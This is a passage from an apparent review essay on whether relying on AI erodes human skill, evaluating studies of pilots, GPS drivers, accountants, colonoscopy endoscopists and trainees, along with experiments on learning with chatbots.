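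Lubold and colleagues report that what pilots thought they had done sometimes differed from what they had actually done. The three groups also rated the work as about equally demanding. Macnamara and colleagues' worry that people may not notice their own decline therefore seems reasonable, though these pilots had lost practice through time away, and no AI system was masking their mistakes.

### Drivers and accountants

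Millions of people now use satellite navigation to find routes they once had to work out themselves. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested 50 regular drivers in virtual environments without guidance. Those who had used satellite navigation more over their lives had worse spatial memory. They were less likely to navigate by remembering how landmarks related to one another, and they formed poorer mental maps.

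This could mean that people with a poor sense of direction buy more navigation devices. But when Dahmani and Bohbot asked, heavy users did not say they had started using the devices because they felt they had a poor sense of direction. Dahmani and Bohbot also retested 13 of the drivers three years later, and those who had used satellite navigation more in the meantime showed a steeper decline in spatial memory. The study of the 747 pilots did not test the same people twice. Still, with only 13 people, two or three unusual drivers could produce this pattern, and a driver whose memory was already declining might have started to use the device more. The result is too weak to settle the question, but it is a good reason to do a larger study.

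*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen, Salovaara and colleagues, 2023) is a case study of an accounting firm whose accountants had relied for years on software that automated routine fixed-asset work, such as tracking how machines and buildings lose value. When the firm stopped using the software, it became clear that the accountants no longer understood how to do work they were still responsible for.

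Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain this as a loop. As the accountants came to rely on the software, they and their managers became complacent. They paid less attention to what it was doing, did less to keep up their knowledge and checked the results less carefully. Their skills weakened, which made them rely on the software even more. The accountants and their managers could miss this decline as long as the software was working.

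The case shows how a whole organisation can lose a skill, which an experiment on individual pilots cannot. But it relies on people's accounts, and nobody had tested the accountants before the software arrived. Some of them may never have done the work by hand, so part of the apparent loss may be never-skilling.

### Skills and the abilities beneath them

None of these studies suggests that automation makes people generally less intelligent. In a review in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Cash and colleagues distinguish learned skills, such as flying or arithmetic, from the basic abilities people use to learn and perform them, such as working memory and selective attention. They expect people to lose skills that they hand over entirely to AI, but think the basic abilities will probably be more resilient.

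Their main evidence comes from attempts to improve those abilities. People who practise memory or attention exercises get better at the exercises, but hardly improve at other tasks. They reason that if years of research have found no good way to raise general ability through training, using it less in one kind of work may not lower it much either.

This inference is plausible but uncertain, because an ability that is hard to improve may still be easy to damage. Cash and colleagues acknowledge that schooling seems to change basic abilities modestly, and that nobody yet knows the effects of relying on AI for decades or from early childhood. The drivers may be a counterexample, since spatial memory is closer to a basic ability than beacon navigation is, but they may have lost only the habit of paying attention to landmarks.

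A radiologist's ability to spot tumours is a learned skill, as the Waldo experiment suggested, and Cash and colleagues expect such skills to fade when people hand them over entirely. A radiologist could therefore keep good eyesight, memory and attention but still become worse at seeing a faint tumour.

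## Do endoscopists find fewer growths after working with AI?

Colonoscopy provides most of the direct evidence on whether doctors see less well unaided after working with AI. An endoscopist guides a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly draws it back while looking for polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, growths that can become cancer, and the endoscopist can usually remove them immediately. Hospitals judge endoscopists by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of endoscopists with high rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

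Clinics already record this score, so researchers can look up how well endoscopists did before they introduced the software. The 747 study had no such record for its pilots.

### A fall from 28.4% to 22.4%

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues used such records from four Polish centres. The centres were taking part in a trial of AI and introduced Olympus's polyp-detection software between 25 November and 14 December 2021. From then on, the AI processor turned itself on or off according to the date of the colonoscopy. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

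The researchers compared diagnostic colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after the software arrived. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the software arrived, to give the endoscopists time to get used to it.

Before the AI software arrived, the endoscopists found an adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4%. Afterwards, they found an adenoma in 145 of 648 colonoscopies done without AI, or 22.4%, a fall of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between endoscopists and for the patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69). When the endoscopists used AI in the later period, they found an adenoma in 186 of 734 patients, or 25.3%.

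A commentary in the same journal called this the first real-world clinical evidence consistent with deskilling from AI, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026). If the fall is real and AI caused it, it matters to patients whatever the explanation. But it could have come from differences in the patients, or from changes in the endoscopists' effort or skill.

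### Did the patients change?

Margondai and colleagues say that other measures did not significantly decline, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This part of their objection is weak. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or by about a fifth, the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate. The difference could be chance (p = 0.071), but the number of adenomas varies a lot between patients because a few have many, so a change of the same size is harder to distinguish from chance.

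The endoscopists found 0.062 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy before working with AI and 0.063 after. Advanced adenomas are the larger or more abnormal ones, which are most likely to become cancer. These averages are based on only about 50 advanced adenomas before and 40 after, so the study could easily have missed a one-fifth drop in the rate. If the result holds, though, the endoscopists were mostly missing smaller growths, which are easier to overlook and less dangerous.

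Zhou (2025), reviewing the study for the American College of Gastroenterology in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, is more concerned that the patients differed. Those examined after the software arrived had a median age of 59, down from 62, and 45% were men, up from 38%. Budzyń and colleagues point out that more men should have meant more adenomas, which makes the fall more striking. They say the same about the increased use of sedation, though sedation made no measurable difference in their data. But younger patients should have meant fewer adenomas, and age mattered more than sex. Endoscopists found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones. The adjustment used only these two age groups, so it could not correct for age differences within them.

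Poland also suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The study covers 795 colonoscopies from the first period and 1,382 from the second, including those with AI. The endoscopists weren't necessarily busier, since they had presumably stopped doing the programme's screening. But patients from a waiting list may differ from earlier patients in ways the records don't capture. The reason for the colonoscopy was missing from the records of more than a third of the patients examined without AI.

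The detection rate with AI also suggests that more than unaided skill had changed. In an earlier trial, the same software raised detection by about 20% in relative terms. If nothing else had changed, detection with AI should have been about 34%, but it was 25.3%. The rates with and without AI could both have been low because fewer patients had adenomas, or because endoscopists had become less careful whether or not the software was on.

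The fall was also very uneven across the four centres:

| Centre | Before AI arrived | After, with AI off | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |

The two centres with the highest rates fell the most. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the others had less room to fall, but they also mention regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good spell to be followed by a more ordinary one. The five women's rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. The five women therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the shortfall. There is no obvious reason why AI would damage women's skill more than men's, so a few endoscopists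 may have had an exceptional autumn or a different mix of patients in the winter.

### Skill or effort?

Even if the endoscopists really did find fewer adenomas in similar patients, they might not have lost any skill. An endoscopist who withdraws the camera a little faster or looks a little less carefully on days without AI will find fewer adenomas. Withdrawal times would have been a useful check on this, but the study had no data on them.

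Budzyń and colleagues' own explanation is roughly that the endoscopists made less effort. They assume that people who rely on AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they have to decide without it. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British organisation that gathers scientists' comments for journalists, also suggested that experts might put less effort into their own decisions once AI arrives. Lower effort would be a change of habit, and it might disappear if the endoscopists knew about it or stopped using the software.

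The endoscopists' limited exposure to AI also makes lost skill less likely. The analysis included 734 colonoscopies with AI, or about 39 per endoscopist. The endoscopists also used AI in some of the 400 colonoscopies that the researchers left out, and perhaps in some screening. They still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without it. In the research on unused skills, even people who stopped practising altogether took months to lose half of their gains in accuracy. It would be surprising if a skill built over decades faded so much in three months of slightly reduced practice, but a habit of waiting for the software's marks could form much faster.

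The endoscopists may also have become more likely to notice a slightly raised spot and decide it wasn't worth removing. The study does not report how often they removed harmless tissue, which would have helped show whether this happened.

In December 2025 the journal printed several letters about the study. Van de Sande and colleagues offered a more benign interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. Endoscopists who can count on software to spot polyps may practise spotting them less and pay more attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing hidden areas of the bowel and judging which growths matter. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the software is missing or wrong. The Polish study did not record how well the endoscopists exposed the bowel, so it can't test this idea directly. But better exposure should reveal more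 adenomas, and any such gain was too small to prevent the fall in detection on days without AI.

Levartovsky and Kopylov asked about sessile serrated lesions, which are usually flat growths that, like adenomas, can become cancer but look quite different. Budzyń and colleagues had left these lesions out of their detection rate so that it would be the same measure that earlier research had linked to later cancers. A third letter, by Kyle Lam, was about less experienced endoscopists.

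In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed that the effect might be larger for serrated lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort. They also agreed that there was little evidence on less experienced endoscopists. They described their study as hypothesis-generating and said that researchers needed to determine whether the effect was real.

They also repeated the original paper's suggestion that some randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in colonoscopy. In many trials, endoscopists found more adenomas with AI than without it. If using AI makes endoscopists worse at working without it, some of these trials may have compared AI with an artificially poor alternative. Zhou finds this hard to support without checking whether the endoscopists doing the unaided colonoscopies in each trial had been using AI.

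### Three years in Japan

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed endoscopists at one Japanese centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre had installed detection software in half of its endoscopy rooms and split patients equally between rooms with and without it, so the endoscopists worked both with and without AI throughout. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with the software to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They excluded examinations by novices and classed the other endoscopists as high detectors if they had found adenomas in at least 25% of colonoscopies before the software arrived, and as low detectors otherwise.

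They tracked performance with a cumulative sum, a running total that can reveal a gradual change. In its simplest form, with a target of 25%, a colonoscopy that finds an adenoma adds 0.75 and one that finds none subtracts 0.25. An endoscopist who finds adenomas in a quarter of patients ends at zero. One who finds them in 30 of 100 patients ends at 5, because 30 × 0.75 − 70 × 0.25 = 5. If an endoscopist's skill faded, a graph of the total would start to bend downwards.

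In the colonoscopies without AI, detection did not decline over the three years. High detectors improved and low detectors showed no significant change. When using AI, both groups improved.

This is reassuring, especially since the study lasted about twelve times as long as the Polish follow-up. Regression to the mean can't explain the high detectors' improvement, since people chosen for high scores would normally score slightly lower the next time. But the study had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used the software. Better training or equipment over those three years could have improved everyone's detection and hidden a loss caused by AI.

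An editorial in *Endoscopy*, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), called the study the first robust evidence that long-term use of the software does not deskill endoscopists. That claim is too strong for a study at one centre without such a comparison group. The editorial acknowledges that developers of the software were on the study team, which could have biased the results. It also contrasts the study with the Polish one, where it says detection fell most among less experienced endoscopists. This is wrong, because the Polish study included only experienced endoscopists, and their years of experience made no measurable difference to how often they found adenomas.

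Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noticed a more worrying pattern in the Japanese data. Without the software, endoscopists had found more large adenomas, more high-grade ones (those with the most abnormal cells) and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. Henry and East suggest that the software may draw endoscopists' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. This would be an effect of using AI, whether or not the endoscopists' unaided skill had changed.

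*Reply to Henry and East* (Okumura et al., 2026) reports that endoscopists found similar numbers of high-grade adenomas in two groups of equal size, 79 without the software and 72 with it. The reply also gives these results as 4.6% and 3.0%, a much bigger difference. These percentages are presumably shares of all the growths found, since 79 is only 3.4% of the 2,356 patients in each group. If the software helped endoscopists find many more small growths, the high-grade ones would make up a smaller share even if endoscopists found just as many of them.

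The gap in invasive cancers is harder to dismiss. Endoscopists found 31 without the software and 16 with it, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in 25. In their reply, Okumura's group argue that the software mainly helps with small, subtle growths, so it would make little difference to finding these cancers, which averaged 20.6 millimetres across. They think it more likely that the patients differed in ways the matching missed. They may be right, but such differences would also make the study's other comparisons between the two groups less reliable, though they matter less for the finding that unaided detection did not decline over time.

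### Two studies from 2026

*Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron, McKee and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study, covering more than 334,000 colonoscopies at the US Veterans Health Administration. Between October 2022 and February 2023, 42 randomly selected facilities received GI Genius, a detection system made by a different company from the one used in the Polish study. Their adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9%, while the rate at 97 comparison facilities fell from 51.8% to 51.1%. The endoscopists with GI Genius did not remove noticeably more harmless tissue, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. This suggests that the devices helped them find adenomas, rather than just making them readier to remove tissue.

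The study did not measure unaided detection after the devices arrived, and it had no record of whether the software was on during each colonoscopy. In a survey of 124 of the endoscopists, about three-quarters said they used it in more than 80% of screening and follow-up colonoscopies, so the 54.9% figure includes both aided and unaided colonoscopies. Dominitz and colleagues say any deskilling "remains undetermined".

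Their results help test the suggestion that trials exaggerate AI's benefit because using it has made endoscopists worse when they work without it. Facilities with AI gained about five points relative to comparison facilities that had not received the devices. This is less than the average gain of 8.1 points that Budzyń and colleagues cite from 20 randomised trials, so some exaggeration is possible, but a decline in unaided skill cannot account for the whole benefit. The Veterans Health Administration has since decided to buy the devices for all its facilities, so it will soon have few endoscopists who have never used them.

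A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), measured what happened after endoscopists stopped using AI. (Mori also co-authored the Polish study.) Thirteen endoscopists worked without AI, then with GI Genius, then without it again. Each aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase, and together they did 5,013. The researchers counted the share of colonoscopies that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, whether or not it was an adenoma.

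The six experienced endoscopists, who had each done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, found such a polyp in 28.3% of patients before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. Three of them did better unaided at the end than at the start, and three did worse. The seven less experienced endoscopists went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then to 36.3% without it. But three of the seven did only a few colonoscopies in the last phase, and after adjusting for differences between endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp were about the same as at the start. Pedersen and colleagues found neither a lasting improvement nor deskilling, though they had expected AI to help both groups and the improvement to last.

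This trial is the best evidence so far against a large loss of skill in experienced endoscopists. The confidence interval for their odds of finding a polyp after using AI runs from 24% lower to 12% higher than before. Their detection rate could still have fallen by up to about five percentage points, but a fall as large as the Polish one is unlikely. Like the Polish study, the trial had no comparison group that never used AI. Everyone also went through the phases in the same order, so other changes over the months could have hidden a small loss.

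The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Norwegian trial did not count polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, and the Polish endoscopists found about as many advanced adenomas as before, so perhaps working with AI affects only how well endoscopists find small growths. The Norwegian endoscopists also stopped using AI in the last phase, while the Polish ones alternated between days with and without it. Endoscopists who expect to have the software back soon may be more tempted to ease off without it. But the Japanese endoscopists also alternated, and their detection did not decline.

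### What a decisive trial would have to measure

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which every endoscopist works both with and without AI, in random order. Crossover trials usually allow time for the effects of one treatment to wear off before the next begins. Researchers would have to take measurements during that interval to learn whether the effect of working with AI lasts.

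In one possible design, all the endoscopists would first work unaided for a few months. The researchers would then randomly assign half of them to use AI while the others continued without it. Next, everyone would work unaided again, and the researchers would compare the two groups. Finally, the groups would swap roles. Both groups would see patients from the same clinics during the same months, so a suspended screening programme should affect them equally. If the researchers also assigned patients to endoscopists at random, they would need to rely less on statistical adjustments.

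The researchers would need to know what the endoscopists missed as well as what they found. A second endoscopist, unaware of the first one's findings, could examine some of the patients again straight afterwards. Less intrusively, the endoscopists could watch recorded colonoscopies with the software off and report any polyps they saw. If some recordings contained polyps and others didn't, the researchers could count hits and false alarms and tell whether an endoscopist's sensitivity or criterion had changed.

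To separate skill from effort, researchers would have to record how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, excluding the time spent removing polyps. They should also give the endoscopists a good reason to try hard on the recorded test. An endoscopist who does as well as before on that test but finds fewer adenomas in patients has probably become less careful. One who does worse on both may have lost skill, which the researchers could check by repeating the tests over several months without AI. If performance recovers within a few days, the endoscopist was probably just out of the habit of working alone. The trial should also count small adenomas, advanced adenomas and serrated lesions separately, since AI may affect them differently.

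Such a trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, researchers would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each half. Detecting a fall of three points would take about 3,400 in each half. Both figures assume that patients' results are independent, but some endoscopists find far more growths than others, so the numbers needed would be higher. The trial would also need many more endoscopists than the 19 in Poland or the 13 in Norway, so that a few people's good or bad months could not decide the result.

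Some patients in the trial would have to go without AI, and the correspondence about the Polish study raised the question of whether this would disadvantage them. Withholding AI seems defensible for now. Zhou reports that Stanford's endoscopy unit tried GI Genius for three months, found no significant difference in detection and did not continue with it. In 2025 the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against such software because the evidence about its effect on cancer was so uncertain. A large European trial is now examining that effect, according to *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026). If the European trial shows that AI prevents cancers or deaths, researchers will find it much harder to justify months of unaided colonoscopies.

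## What happens to people who learn with the machine from the start?

The Polish endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies before the software arrived, so they already had the skill to work without it. A trainee who starts with the software may never build that skill.

People learn to see by making an attempt and then finding out whether they were right. The novices whom Sha and colleagues trained had to choose between two X-rays before a red frame marked the right one. If the frame had appeared first, they could have clicked on the right image without comparing the two, and would never have found out what they would have missed.

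*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) relates this to the distinction psychologists draw between performance and learning. Performance is how well someone does a task during practice, and learning is the change that remains later, under different conditions. Practice that feels harder because people have to remember things and catch their own mistakes often produces more durable learning. Help that makes practice easier can therefore improve performance while reducing learning.

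Fan writes the amount learned as

ΔK = K₁ − K₀

where K₀ is a person's unaided ability before a period of using AI and K₁ is their unaided ability afterwards, including whether it lasts and carries over to new problems. Many studies of trainees measure only the quality of the work they do with the AI on, which can rise while ΔK is zero or negative.

Trainees may not notice that they have learned little. Tsim and colleagues cite a study in which at least 95% of 157 first-year medical students overestimated how well they had done with simulated patients. They also mention a second-year resident who struggled to explain the reasoning in their own flawless AI-generated note.

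### Trainees with the software on

*Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025) studied eight radiology residents in Italy, four in their first year and four in their third. The residents looked at chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients and scored how badly the disease had affected the lungs, on a scale from 0 to 18. They scored 50 X-rays alone, 50 with the option of asking an AI system for its scores, and 50 with the AI's scores always on the screen. When they had the choice, they asked for the AI's scores 70% of the time.

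With the AI, the residents' scores came closer to those that five specialists had agreed on. Agreement among the residents, measured from 0 to 1, also rose, from 0.67 without the AI to 0.81 when its scores were always visible. But the residents would probably have agreed more even if they had learned nothing, because they were all looking at the same suggested scores.

Savardi and colleagues also examined what happened when the AI was wrong by more than 2 points, the largest error experts had considered acceptable. When the AI's error was between 2 and 3 points, the residents' errors grew about as fast as the AI's. When it was larger, their errors stopped growing, and Savardi and colleagues describe the residents as resilient. However, the residents' average error in these cases was almost 3 points, still above the acceptable limit. Some of those X-rays may simply have been difficult. No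 resident scored the same X-ray with and without the AI, so it's unclear how much of the error came from following it.

Although the paper presents the AI as a training aid, it reports no later test with the AI off. Its results therefore show how well the residents worked with the AI, but not whether they learned more or less than they would have without it.

The ENDOAID-TRAIN trial in Hong Kong was much larger. *Effect of real-time computer-aided polyp detection system (ENDO-AID) on adenoma detection* (Lau, Ho and colleagues, 2023) analysed 766 colonoscopies by 22 trainees, each of whom had done fewer than 500 before. The trainees found at least one adenoma in 57.5% of patients when they used Olympus's detection software and in 44.5% when they didn't. The software made no measurable difference to how often they found advanced adenomas. The trainees removed harmless tissue from 52% of patients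 when they used the software and from 35% when they didn't.

Trainees who had done fewer than 200 colonoscopies gained the most. Their detection rate was 60.0% with the software and 41.9% without it, while the more experienced trainees' rates were 56.5% and 45.5%. So the beginners did better with the software than the more experienced trainees did without it.

The trial did not test how training with AI affects unaided skill. Lau and colleagues randomly assigned patients, not trainees, to the software. All the trainees performed colonoscopies both with and without it, so no group had trained entirely without AI. The main results also do not compare the trainees' unaided detection at the start and end of the trial.

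*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pools randomised trials up to May 2026. Its listed outcomes compare detection with and without the software, and do not include how well trainees later work alone. Radiology studies often make the same comparison. In *AI-Assisted X-ray Fracture Detection in Residency Training*, four residents found 77% of fractures with AI and 58% without it, and the three least experienced benefited most. These results are good for patients while the software is on, but they also show how much a trainee's performance may depend on it.

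### Six endoscopists after their training

*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence on never-skilling. It analysed records from one Polish centre, where three endoscopists had trained with detection software and three without it. The study examined the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each of them did without the software after training.

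The AI-trained endoscopists did better, finding adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the conventionally trained ones. They also found sessile lesions, which have no stalk, in 12.5% of patients, compared with 7.1%.

Orzeszko and colleagues think that the software's frequent alerts, including the false ones, got the trainees into the habit of inspecting the bowel thoroughly. The AI-trained endoscopists did take about a minute longer to withdraw the camera, although withdrawal times were missing for 38% of the colonoscopies.

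The software may also have given trainees feedback they would not otherwise get. A pathologist examines the growths an endoscopist removes, but usually nobody tells the endoscopist what they missed. In the Hong Kong trial, supervisors were supposed to point out polyps the trainee had passed over, but they reported only one in each half of the trial. Lau and colleagues cite research suggesting that endoscopists miss up to 26% of adenomas, so the supervisors probably missed many too. When the software marks a polyp in a part of the bowel the trainee has already looked at, the trainee learns that they missed it.

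However, this study is weak evidence that training with AI helps, because it compares only three people with three others. Having 6,000 patients makes each endoscopist's detection rate more precise, but the two groups of endoscopists could still differ in other ways. Orzeszko and colleagues cite earlier research in which trainees' rates ranged from 14% to 36%, so a gap of five points could easily reflect who was in each group. Even if all three AI-trained endoscopists had outscored all three others, that result would occur by chance one time in 20. The trainees were also not randomly assigned to the groups, and they may have had different mentors.

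### When AI is the teacher

AI can also help people practise on cases where a wrong answer harms nobody. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes an experiment in which 12 residents learned to grade breast ultrasound images. After training, those who had studied alone scored an average of 38, those who had studied with computer-aided diagnosis scored 52, and those who had studied face to face with an expert scored 54. The review concludes that AI can come close to an expert teacher, but an experiment with 12 people in three groups is only weak evidence for this.

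Experiments on medical students have had mixed results. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* describes one in which students who trained with AI got better at identifying hip fractures, especially if they had started with low scores. In another, students who used AI to learn to read chest X-rays did no better than a comparison group. The review suggests that the amount of practice and the accuracy of the software explain the difference. The hip group practised on 100 cases and the chest group on only 15, and the chest software was less accurate because it had to identify several kinds of finding.

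Learning through ordinary practice can be slow. *Improving the diagnostic performance of inexperienced readers for thyroid nodules* reports on 26 readers whose accuracy without AI rose from 68.0% to 71.2% after they studied 3,000 cases by themselves. Using AI then raised it to 75.8%, a larger gain than the practice had produced, with almost no effort. This gives busy trainees an obvious reason to rely on the software, although only the practice will help them when it is off.

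Students taught by an AI may also learn its mistakes, which would be mis-skilling. Tsim and colleagues give the example of a 2026 experiment by Teng and colleagues, in which misleading AI explanations made medical students' diagnoses less accurate than they were with no explanation. The students' confidence also stopped matching whether they were right. Mis-skilling is plausible, but this experiment does not demonstrate it, because the students may only have been deferring to the explanations. To demonstrate mis-skilling, researchers would have to take the AI away and show that students still make its particular mistakes on new cases. Savardi and colleagues did not run this test with the residents whose errors had grown along with the AI's.

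### Two experiments on reasoning

Some larger or better-controlled experiments have tested people without AI after they had used it. The two described here concern reasoning rather than perception, so they can show how AI help affects learning in general but not how much it affects learning to see a tumour.

Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports that in 2026 Shen and Tamkin, of the AI company Anthropic, gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task. The task used a library, or collection of ready-made code, that was new to them. All the engineers could search the web and read instructions, and the researchers prompted half of them to use an AI assistant as well. On a quiz afterwards, the engineers with AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. Those with AI did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code. Fan adds that the engineers with AI did not finish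 the task significantly faster.

These engineers were professionals, but they were still learning the new library. Their difficulty diagnosing errors is concerning because people who use AI to write code need that skill to check the code.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 people in total. In one experiment, participants worked on 12 fraction problems, and some had a chatbot that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used it solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone. They also skipped 20% of the problems, compared with 11%.

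Some of this gap may have come from how Liu and colleagues selected participants. They excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone who was bad at fractions could pass this test by copying the chatbot's answers. The group with AI may therefore have kept more weak participants. The researchers acknowledged this and ran a second experiment that tested everyone on three easy problems before the chatbot was available.

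In the second experiment, people who had worked with AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the others. They skipped 10%, compared with 7%, a difference that could be due to chance. When Liu and colleagues corrected the flaw, the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the evidence that AI made people give up more often became much weaker. They report that a third experiment, on reading comprehension, also supported their conclusions.

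### Asking for answers or for help

People used the chatbot in different ways, and Liu and colleagues asked them about this at the end of the second experiment.

| How people used the AI | Number of people | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarifications | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Comparison group without AI | 277 | 77% | 7% |

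The people who asked for answers did worst and accounted for the loss in the group with AI. Those who asked for hints did about as well as people who had never had the chatbot, so asking for hints may have protected their learning but did not measurably improve it.

The people who had a chatbot but didn't use it show why this comparison can mislead. They worked alone, just as the comparison group did, but solved 12 percentage points more of the final problems, probably because people who ignore an easy source of answers are more able or determined to begin with. People who ask for hints may differ from people who ask for answers in the same way. The groups scored similarly on the first three problems, but those problems were too few and too easy to rule this out.

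Fan describes the same pattern, with the same weakness, in other experiments. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, engineers who stayed mentally engaged while using the AI learned more than those who delegated to it. In an experiment with 211 people, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, so AI help does not always reduce learning. The gains were mostly among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it.

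The strongest evidence that the type of help matters comes from Bastani and colleagues, who randomly assigned about a thousand school students to different versions of an AI mathematics tutor or to no tutor. Students who used an ordinary chatbot later scored 17% lower on an unaided exam than those without AI, while students who used a version designed to give hints showed no detectable loss. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues, 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations, a large effect. Like Sha and colleagues' novices, they made the attempts themselves and got feedback afterwards.

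### From an afternoon to a career

Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after about 15 minutes of work, which is too short a time for anyone to forget how to do fractions. The people who worked without AI had just practised on similar problems, which may have helped them. The others had unexpectedly lost the AI's help, and their pay did not depend on right answers, so some may not have thought the last three problems were worth the effort. The experiment shows that a short period of help can affect what people do next, but the effect might not last until the next day.

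Shen and Tamkin's quiz shows only that engineers learned less from one task. An engineer who keeps using the library for months has many more chances to learn it.

A few studies have measured learning after a longer delay. Most of the gain Contractor and Reyes found remained after a week. Barcaui reported in 2025 that students who had been free to use a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than a comparison group on a surprise test 45 days later. Fan also describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the kinds of problems it could answer. They did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered, but their unsupervised results improved. This is what one would expect if students were handing in the chatbot's work and learning less, though other things may have changed over the same period.

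None of these studies lasted nearly as long as a radiologist's training. Small losses might add up over that time, since a resident who learns less from each case brings less knowledge to the next one, or the resident might catch up later. Dutch residents' gains in image interpretation halve every year, so about half of their total improvement comes in the first year. If software answered first throughout that year, a resident might lose much of this improvement permanently, or might make it a year late.

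To find out which, researchers would have to randomly assign residents to train with or without the software, follow them for several years and then test both groups without it. Residents who don't use AI at all may become hard to find. In a recent survey that Tsim and colleagues cite, 85.5% of graduate medical trainees said they used AI tools for clinical decisions, academic writing or research, and 97.1% had received no formal instruction in AI.

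## When does the loss of a skill matter?

When the Polish colonoscopy study came out, Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, thought the big question would be whether its result mattered. He argues in Rosenbluth's article *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* that new technology has often made old medical skills obsolete without harm. His examples include the stethoscope, which replaced eighteenth-century methods of examining the heart and lungs.

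### The case for letting skills go

Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, once worried that younger colleagues who had trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would be unable to fix complications because they "don't know how to open the abdomen." As Tanner (2026) reports in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, he now says that the technology improved until surgeons could handle many of those complications without open surgery. The skill the younger surgeons lacked had become less necessary. If hospitals had held back keyhole surgery until every trainee had mastered the open operation, many patients would have had larger wounds.

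In *The Age of De-Skilling* (2025), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues that most skill loss is of this harmless kind. Sailors who adopted the sextant gave up an older and more detailed way of reading the stars, and satellite navigation later made the sextant unnecessary. Engineers replaced slide rules with calculators. Each time, individuals became less skilled but overall performance improved.

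Appiah adds that people have always relied on skills they don't have. Making a pencil takes foresters, miners and chemists, and nobody can do all of it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he could still talk about elms because other people could identify them. On this view, a radiologist who relies on software to find nodules is in much the same position as one who relies on a pathologist to examine the tissue.

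Giving up a skill can also free people for other work. Radiologists in the MASAI trial, for example, found more cancers with AI and had much less reading to do. Theo Zanos, head of the AI division at the American hospital group Northwell Health, says that radiologists are scarcer than ever, so the time they save is valuable. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, point out that outside aids such as writing have often led people to reorganise their mental work rather than do less of it. They think the danger is in delegating without any structure, such as a requirement that the AI justify its answers.

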